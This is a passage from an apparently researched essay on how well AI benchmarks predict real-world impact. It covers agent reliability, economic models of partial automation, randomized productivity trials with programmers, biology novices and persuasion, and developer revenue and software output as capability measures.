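Agents do much better when something outside them reports their errors. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, found that nearly all of them eventually recovered from errors the game reported, such as trying to build on an invalid site. They did worse at remembering details from the instructions when no error message prompted them. This gives software an advantage over many other kinds of work, because a program that crashes produces an error message, while a false assumption in a business plan produces no such warning.

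Engineers can also reduce errors by asking a model for several answers at each step and taking the most common one. If three answers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right then rises to 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this kind of voting to solve a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million steps.

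This method works only if someone can define the steps in advance, a program can compare the answers, and errors differ from one attempt to the next. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors are concentrated on a few hard steps, where several attempts may well produce the same wrong answer. The million-step result shows that length alone is not an obstacle. An open-ended project is harder because nobody can list all its steps at the start, and a bad choice may go unnoticed for weeks.

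### Reliability at any length

An agent can also be too unreliable to use on tasks well within its time horizon. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its work.

Their own study tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 research and web tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and repeated the tests with reworded instructions and with tools that sometimes failed. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. Reliability improved only slightly over two years, and barely at all on the research and web tasks. Agents handled broken tools well but often failed when the researchers reworded a request.

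Users can see far fewer failures even when scores on Rabanser and colleagues' measures improve slowly, because the measures are designed to be independent of accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If an agent's success rate rose from 10% to 90% on every task, its score would stay at 0.64, although it would fail one-ninth as often.

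Average success also hides differences in consistency that matter to users. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran current models five times on each of its engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 9. A user who can easily check several attempts would get more from Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs a model to succeed on the same task every time would do better with GPT-6 Astra. A 50% time horizon does not measure this difference.

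Realistic conditions can reduce agents' success more than random failures do. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents on clean tasks and on harder versions with hazards added to the environment. The five models that did best on the clean tasks had a success rate of 92.9% on those tasks and 46.3% on the harder versions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of the harder versions even when the best of four attempts counted. Most of the lost tasks were therefore ones the agents could no longer do at all, so better consistency would not recover them. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth on the clean tasks to first on the harder ones. Success halved even though no run had more than 70 steps or required days of work.

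### Missing context and the cost of checking

Epoch AI's example of email shows that a short task can still be hard to automate. A reply to a job offer depends on whether the recipient wants the job, and a follow-up message may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. An AI system can write either email in seconds once it has this information. Supplying it might require companies to record meetings and give the system access to private files, which raises security and privacy problems that a longer time horizon would not solve.

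People gather much of this information by doing the job. METR's outside contractors, for example, worked far more slowly than the staff who maintained its software. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that a static benchmark measures only the ability a model has on release, and argues that tests should also measure what an agent learns while it works. An agent that starts every task without experience may remain as slow or error-prone as a new contractor, even if it can work through very long tasks.

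These limits overlap with task length. Whoever does one piece of a large task needs to know about the other pieces. For this reason, an idea Epoch AI considers seems absurd: that AI could automate the whole economy if it could do every one-second task, since people could split larger tasks into pieces. Long tasks may be hard for AI partly because there is more information to carry forward, so the apparent effect of length on success may be an effect of missing context.

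The time an expert spends checking the AI's work also limits the speed-up, even if the AI never fails, as in the GDPval calculation. A longer time horizon would not raise that limit unless review also became quicker or less necessary. A system that recognised its own mistakes would help more. If it completes 90 of 100 tasks correctly and can identify the ten failures, a person needs to check ten results instead of 100. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but that on the research and web tasks they had become no better at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones.

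How much checking a system needs depends on how people use it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They suggest that coding assistants spread despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. The same success rate can therefore lead to wide adoption in one use and almost none in another.

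### From one task to a whole job

Even if AI does some tasks perfectly, the tasks left to people limit how much faster the whole job can get done. Suppose AI does half of a ten-hour job ten times as fast. That half now takes 30 minutes, but the other half still takes five hours. The whole job takes 5.5 hours, so it gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would still take five hours, so it could get done at most twice as fast.

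| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in what they call a weak-link model. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks and AI multiplies the amount of one by ten. Output rises 5.5-fold if the tasks are perfect substitutes, 3.2-fold if the elasticity is 1, and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much of the automated task gets done. Writing more software, for example, does not remove the need to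 find out what customers want. Because the tasks that people still do limit output, Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth only slowly.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study jobs in which the quality of each task affects the value of all the others. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a job has ten tasks, a worker does each with a quality of 0.9, and the value of the result is the product of the ten qualities, 0.9^10, or 0.35. If AI takes over five tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend more time on the other five. If that raises their quality to 0.97, the value rises to 0.51, an increase of 45%.

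In this model, partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable and raise the worker's pay. But an AI system that did just one of the ten tasks at a quality of 0.7 would cut the value of the whole output by 22% unless the worker used the saved time well. A firm may therefore wait until AI can do several tasks well and then automate them together.

Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues focus on the order of the steps. When AI does several neighbouring steps, a person may need to check only the final result. Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person ten minutes, and checking each unbroken run of AI steps takes five minutes. If AI does the first, third and fifth steps, the job takes 35 minutes, with 20 for the two human steps and 15 for three checks. If AI does the first three steps, the job takes 25 minutes because it needs only one check.

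In this model, length matters because a system that can sustain longer runs of steps needs fewer checks. Gains can also be sudden. If AI can do every step except the third, the job takes 20 minutes, with ten for the human step and five for each of two checks. Once AI can also do the third step, the job takes five minutes. A modest improvement on one step has then made the job four times faster, a larger gain than earlier improvements brought. The example assumes that a five-minute check is enough for the whole job, which is less plausible for a long project, where an error could be in many more places.

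Companies can also reorganize work so that the slowest human steps matter less. A firm that checks every invoice by hand could check a sample and accept a few more mistakes. A design team that can produce drafts ten times faster could test many drafts with customers instead of debating one. The 1.8-fold figure is based on the assumption that a job keeps the same mix of tasks, so it is a better guide to the first months after adoption than to the following decade. But reorganization cannot remove every human step, because the law requires some and customers want a person to be responsible for others.

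### What would show that length is the limit

A direct experiment would give agents a complete project and, separately, the same project split into short stages. Each stage would start from correct work and include all the necessary information. If agents completed the stages but failed the whole project, they would be failing because they couldn't carry work across many steps. If they also failed the stages, length would not be the main problem. Zhao recommends a similar test, with repeated runs of the same task at several lengths.

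Usage data from real workplaces could help show whether task length is the main limit. If it is, we would expect companies to automate short tasks before long ones that need similar context and checking. We would also expect a new model with a longer time horizon to increase use mainly on tasks that were previously too long. If companies instead use AI far more after they connect an existing model to their files, or after they find a quicker way to check its work, then lack of context or slow checking was limiting their use.

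The results so far suggest that task length matters but is not the main bottleneck for most work. At OpenAI, agents' success rate differed far more between types of research work than between shorter and longer tasks. In the MIT study, success fell only slightly with task length across a wide range of written work. In a randomized trial by Merali, AI helped people less on agentic tasks than on others. This fits the argument that length is the bottleneck, but agentic tasks also need more context and checking. The case for length as the main bottleneck is strongest in software and AI research, where projects are long, much of the context is already in files, and automatic tests catch many mistakes.

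## Randomized trials of people working with AI

If programmers who use a high-scoring AI model finish more work than those who use a low-scoring one, the model may have helped them, but good programmers may also be quicker to adopt new models. A randomized trial can separate these explanations. Researchers assign the models at random, so with enough participants the groups are alike in skill and motivation and differ only in the model. If one group then does better, the model caused the difference.

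A trial can also avoid the shared-trend problem, because all the participants can work in the same month with models released years apart.

Tests of an AI system alone can't show how much it helps people, and they are sometimes misleading. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science problems that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, though lower than expert data scientists. ChatGPT would have scored poorly on a benchmark made of these problems, even though it helped the consultants.

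### One trial with thirteen models

Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) also varied which AI model people used. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them from the online research platform Prolific. About 79% had at least three years' experience. The tasks came from participants' own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing test results, and took 26 minutes on average.

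The trial randomly assigned each person to work alone or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals then graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so they had a reason to work quickly and well. Across all 13 models, access to AI raised base pay per minute by 81% and raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91.

The differences between models are more useful for prediction. Task time fell by 8% with each additional year of model progress, measured by release date, and by 6.3% with each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). The result for release date was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the one for compute was not (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but this split depends on the uncertain compute result.

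A gain of 8% a year is slow compared with the improvement in tests of AI systems working alone. It saves two minutes on a 25-minute task, and at that rate task times would halve in about eight years. In METR's original trend, time horizons doubled every seven months.

The 8% may also be an overestimate. In the analysis, Merali gave people without AI a model date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Unless Merali also controlled for having any AI, part of the 8% reflects the difference between AI and no AI.

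The gains depended heavily on the type of task. On analytical tasks, AI raised total pay, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute. On agentic tasks, which required several steps with other software, it raised pay by only $0.34 a minute. A year of model progress cut the time for analytical tasks by 10.7% and for agentic tasks by 4.8%, though the agentic figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had only a text chatbot with little access to tools, which could explain how to make a project timeline in a spreadsheet but could not open the spreadsheet. The small gain on agentic tasks is therefore weak evidence about current agents, which can operate software themselves.

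Merali also compared the quality of work by people, by models and by the two together, on the analytical tasks only.

| Who did the task | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5–6 |

The grade for models working alone rose by half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, but the grade for people using the models stayed the same however strong the model was. People improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

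Merali concludes that users bring excellent answers down towards their own level. This cost them money, since many of the strongest models' unedited answers would have earned the bonus. Participants may have failed to recognise a good answer, or they may have described the task to the model less fully than Merali did when testing it alone. In either case, a prediction based only on the models' scores would have included an improvement in quality that users did not get.

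### From task times to national productivity

Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Merali uses Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of tasks AI can affect (19.9%), labour's share of the cost (57%) and the average saving in labour cost on those tasks. For the saving, Merali starts from the 81% gain and assumes task times keep falling by 8% a year. By the middle of the decade, a worker with AI would produce 2.75 times as much per hour as one without it, a gain of 175%. Multiplying 0.199, 0.57 and 1.75 gives 19.9%.

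The mistake is using a gain in output where the formula requires a saving in cost. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36% of the original time for each task, which saves 64% of the labour cost. With that saving, the estimate falls to 7.2%. Using the tenth year instead of the fifth raises it only to 8.6%. Even if AI did every affected task with no human labour, the formula would give 11.3%.

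Merali also assumes that using AI is profitable on all the affected tasks, whereas Acemoglu adjusts for the share where it is. If it were profitable on only half of them, the estimate would fall from 7.2% to 3.6%. The calculation also applies gains measured on half-hour tasks on a research platform to a fifth of all the work in the economy.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The 19.9% share comes from a 2023 study, and current agents can probably affect more tasks. Merali also leaves out any effect of AI on research itself. Even so, the trial's results do not support the 20% figure. The corrected 7.2% is still several times Acemoglu's own forecast.

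### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's first trial of AI coding tools. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

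Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had forecast a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

Time horizons gave a better warning than benchmark scores, if one accounts for the programmers knowing the software very well. The tasks took them two hours on average. If outsiders would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did on METR's own software, the tasks would have taken them 10 to 36 hours, far longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore gave little reason to expect a speed-up. It could not predict a slowdown, because the programmers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help.

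Programmers in other settings gained from AI. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three trials at companies, with 4,867 programmers in total. Those with an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained more. Becker and colleagues warn that task counts can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces, which is why they defined the tasks before random assignment. But programmers who know a project less well may also have more to gain from AI.

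METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

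The true gain was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the trial. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer held back the long task, the trial would measure no gain.

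METR thinks that only a minority of tasks and programmers were missing, which limits the bias, but the missing tasks may have been unusual. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large benefit. Programmers could therefore partly tell which tasks AI would speed up, and those were the ones they had a reason to withhold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably. Many programmers now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on a single task is hard to define.

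METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant an AI model and gave them eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

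The two models came out only four months apart, so this is far more than Merali's 8% a year. The type of task may explain much of the difference, since participants and models could time the script immediately after each change to see whether it had helped. The result also comes from a pilot with a single task, so the speed-up could be much smaller elsewhere.

### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

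In METR's first trial, AI increased the time programmers took by 19%, but afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. People can also underestimate the benefit of AI, so subtracting 40 percentage points from all such estimates would not correct them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which programmers did a simple task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

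Speed-ups from AI are hard to estimate, partly because people do each task only once and have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. AI also changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The speed-up is large, but the project gains little, because without AI the researcher would never have bothered to make the chart.

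METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group of people.

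METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. AI companies' surveys of their own staff also depend on people guessing their own gains.

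### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading AI models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices do physical laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

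The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

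Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overstated the models' value to novices because experts wrote the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Much of the skill is also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

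The result is a poor guide to current risk. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and the record ECI has since risen from 150 to 167. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held novices back, and people have had more practice using AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Persuasion and donations

High ability carried over to real behaviour much more clearly in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged about 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral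 conversation. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

In the last experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Earlier research had found that methods that change opinions don't always change behaviour, so the researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve.

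The contrast with the biology trial probably has much to do with whether a person comes between the model and the result. A persuasive model talks to the donor directly, and its text is the finished product. In the biology trial, a novice had to get the right advice from a model, recognise it and carry it out by hand. Merali's participants also came between the model and the result, and the quality of the strongest models' work fell when people were involved. Tests of a system alone are therefore likely to predict impact best where the system acts directly.

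Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable factual claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The number of accurate claims alone predicted it less well. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', they made about 12 and lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

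These effects were large but faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The sums were also tiny, and canvassers may do better face to face than by text. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores raise more money.

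### Slow, small and soon out of date

Trials cost far more than tests of a system alone. METR's first trial involved about 490 hours of programmers' work at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in pay, and its estimate still had an interval of 2% to 39%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many tasks. Few organisations could afford a trial for every new model, so trials are hard to turn into a regular series like the ECI.

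Randomized trials also take so long that the models are old by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the laboratory work ended, and the 13 models Merali studied all predate the agents that many programmers now use. METR found in its second trial that better models also make it harder to recruit people who will work without AI.

Most trials are too short to show how AI changes people's skills. The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' trial were no better at technical questions once they had to work without ChatGPT. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved their drafts, but junior lawyers on average did no better on a later task without it. Even three months is too short to show what happens to a profession whose juniors have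 always worked with AI.

Trials of individuals also don't measure what happens when everyone in a company speeds up at once. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that AI agents raised coding productivity more than they raised software output, because the extra code had to wait for colleagues to review it.

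## Use, output and revenue after deployment

Once an AI system is deployed, researchers can measure what customers pay for it, what workers produce with it and how many firms adopt it. These outcomes are closer to social impact than the results of a single-task trial. But they also depend on prices, computing capacity and customers' habits, so any of them can rise without the system improving.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

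In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. If companies pay more for AI, they are probably getting something more useful from it. Competition from cheap open models also tends to hold prices below the value customers receive.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, and it uses this relation as one basis for its forecasts. At that rate, a 5-point rise slightly more than doubles revenue.

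Epoch AI's revenue series provides a test of the rule. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure), because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The table compares the growth in this series with the growth the rule predicts, taking GPT-4, o1, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 as the leading systems at the four dates.

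| Period | Combined run rate | Actual growth | Rise in ECI | Predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 16.5 points | 12.6-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.6-fold | 12.4 points | 6.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 3.5-fold | 7.4 points | 3.1-fold |

The rule fits 2026 well and 2024 badly. It describes the leading developer rather than the pair, but using OpenAI alone would not improve the fit for 2024, because OpenAI earned most of the combined revenue that year. Timing is a more plausible explanation, since o1 came out in December 2024, too late to earn much that year. But if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, represents 2024 instead, the ECI rises by only 3.8 points and the rule predicts 1.8-fold growth, which is too little. With so few data points, an analyst who can choose the delay between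 a model's release and its revenue can make the rule fit almost any result.

The rule also adds little to what the date alone would predict. The record ECI rises about 14 points a year, so "tenfold per 15 points" means nearly the same as "tenfold every 13 months". The two predictions would diverge only if the ECI stopped rising at a steady rate. So far revenue growth has changed pace while the ECI has not. Revenue in You and Bye's series grew at an annual pace of 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold in early 2026.

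Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sustained for a year, those quarterly rates would multiply revenue by 35 and by 4.7, respectively. The slower pace continued in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026). The ECI trend would not have predicted either the speed-up or the slowdown.

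Comparing developers at a single date removes the time trend. The AI Futures Project interprets the ECI as showing that the best Chinese models are about four months behind, or roughly 5 points, so the rule would predict that their developers earn nearly half the leader's revenue. OpenAI's revenue run rate exceeded $20 billion at the end of 2025. You and Bye put every other dedicated model developer except Anthropic, including the Chinese laboratories, below $1 billion.

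Capability may still affect sales. Some companies give their models away, and some customers avoid Chinese suppliers, which could weaken the link between capability and revenue. If buyers want only the best system for hard work, a small lead could also bring most of the revenue. Revenue would then depend on a developer's rank as much as on its score, and the relation between score and revenue for the leader could not be applied to other developers.

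### What else moves revenue

The figures vary in reliability. Anthropic published its quarterly results in a filing for which it is legally responsible. OpenAI is a private company, and its finance chief announced its run rate of over $20 billion (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The figure of $10 billion for its third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed person quoted in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The $65 billion run rate that You and Bye use for Anthropic in July also came from press reports.

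Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud company, which passes $70 to the developer. According to You and Bye, Anthropic would count $100 and OpenAI $70. Comparisons of the two companies' revenue are therefore less reliable than comparisons of their growth.

Run rates exaggerate the scale of a fast-growing business. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report in which an unnamed source says Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12. This method gave $71 billion at the end of September. Actual revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion, based on the revenue per employee and staff numbers in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Run rates are useful for testing a leading indicator because they respond quickly to change, but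 they project one busy month's sales over a whole year.

Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. The company says that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The effect may be larger across the market. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index in which prices of leading US models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and August. After such a fall, customers would have to use about a third more AI to keep revenue level.

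Computing capacity can limit a company's sales no matter how good its model is. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes how demand for Claude Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to tighten its usage limits, after which developers moved back to OpenAI. A company short of capacity can raise its revenue by renting more chips, without improving its model. Anthropic rented more in the third quarter, at short notice and high prices, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss was only about 3% of revenue and also reflected $2 billion in charges for an employee donation programme, so there is little sign that Anthropic grew by selling far below cost.

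Todd asked whether Anthropic, after catching up with OpenAI, would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate of three- to fourfold. In the third quarter the two companies grew at almost the same rate, 47% and nearly 50%, which is almost fivefold a year and falls between Todd's two possibilities. Part of Anthropic's earlier growth therefore probably came from gaining market share, which one should not expect an index of the best available AI to predict.

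Revenue also comes mostly from heavy users. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period. If the retention figure covers all customers, those from a year earlier brought in around two-thirds of the latest revenue. Coding tools drove much of the growth. Revenue is therefore a fairly direct measure of how much AI is worth to software companies and other heavy users, but a poor measure of how widely AI is used.

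### From written code to finished software

Since so much of the spending goes to coding, software is the best place to check whether purchases lead to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of when the programmers began using AI tools. The researchers matched each new AI user with a programmer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when programmers were less likely to be using AI privately.

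The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
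| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Programmers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have started using them just as they began a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias would most likely inflate all the figures, and it could not easily explain why the effect shrinks at each stage.

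They attribute the shrinkage to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and planning releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier weak-link example. At 0.25, the tenfold increase in that example would raise total output by only 26%.

The effect shrinks further when the software reaches the public. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

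These results are a problem for any measure that counts tasks, because a forecaster who took the 180% rise in commits as the rise in software output would overestimate the rise in releases sixfold. Task counts could still be useful for ranking tools, and they ranked the first two generations correctly. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents raised them by 20%. Together, those gains account for the whole 30% rise, so autonomous agents seem to have added almost no releases, although they raised the gain in commits from 140% to 180%. This result may change, because autonomous agents are the newest tools and releases take longer to appear than commits.

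The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Much of the AI's code therefore replaced code that people would have written anyway. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September doesn't show how much the company's output rose.

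Companies can partly remove the bottleneck of human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its programmers to double their output. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore grew about ninefold.

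Quality does not seem to have collapsed, since changes that undo earlier work rose 1.4-fold per programmer, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. But programmers can undo only the mistakes that someone has noticed, and fewer people were looking for mistakes. The AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, possibly because they were more complicated in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

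A company that relaxes its code review can turn more of its coding gains into finished software than a stricter company using the same model. Such differences limit how well any test of the model could predict output, and they make output harder to use as evidence of capability.

### Success in real conversations

AI developers can also use their users' conversations as evidence. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses Claude to sort samples of conversations by task, and to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the AI succeeded. These estimates give something like METR's success curve, but for work that people actually wanted done.

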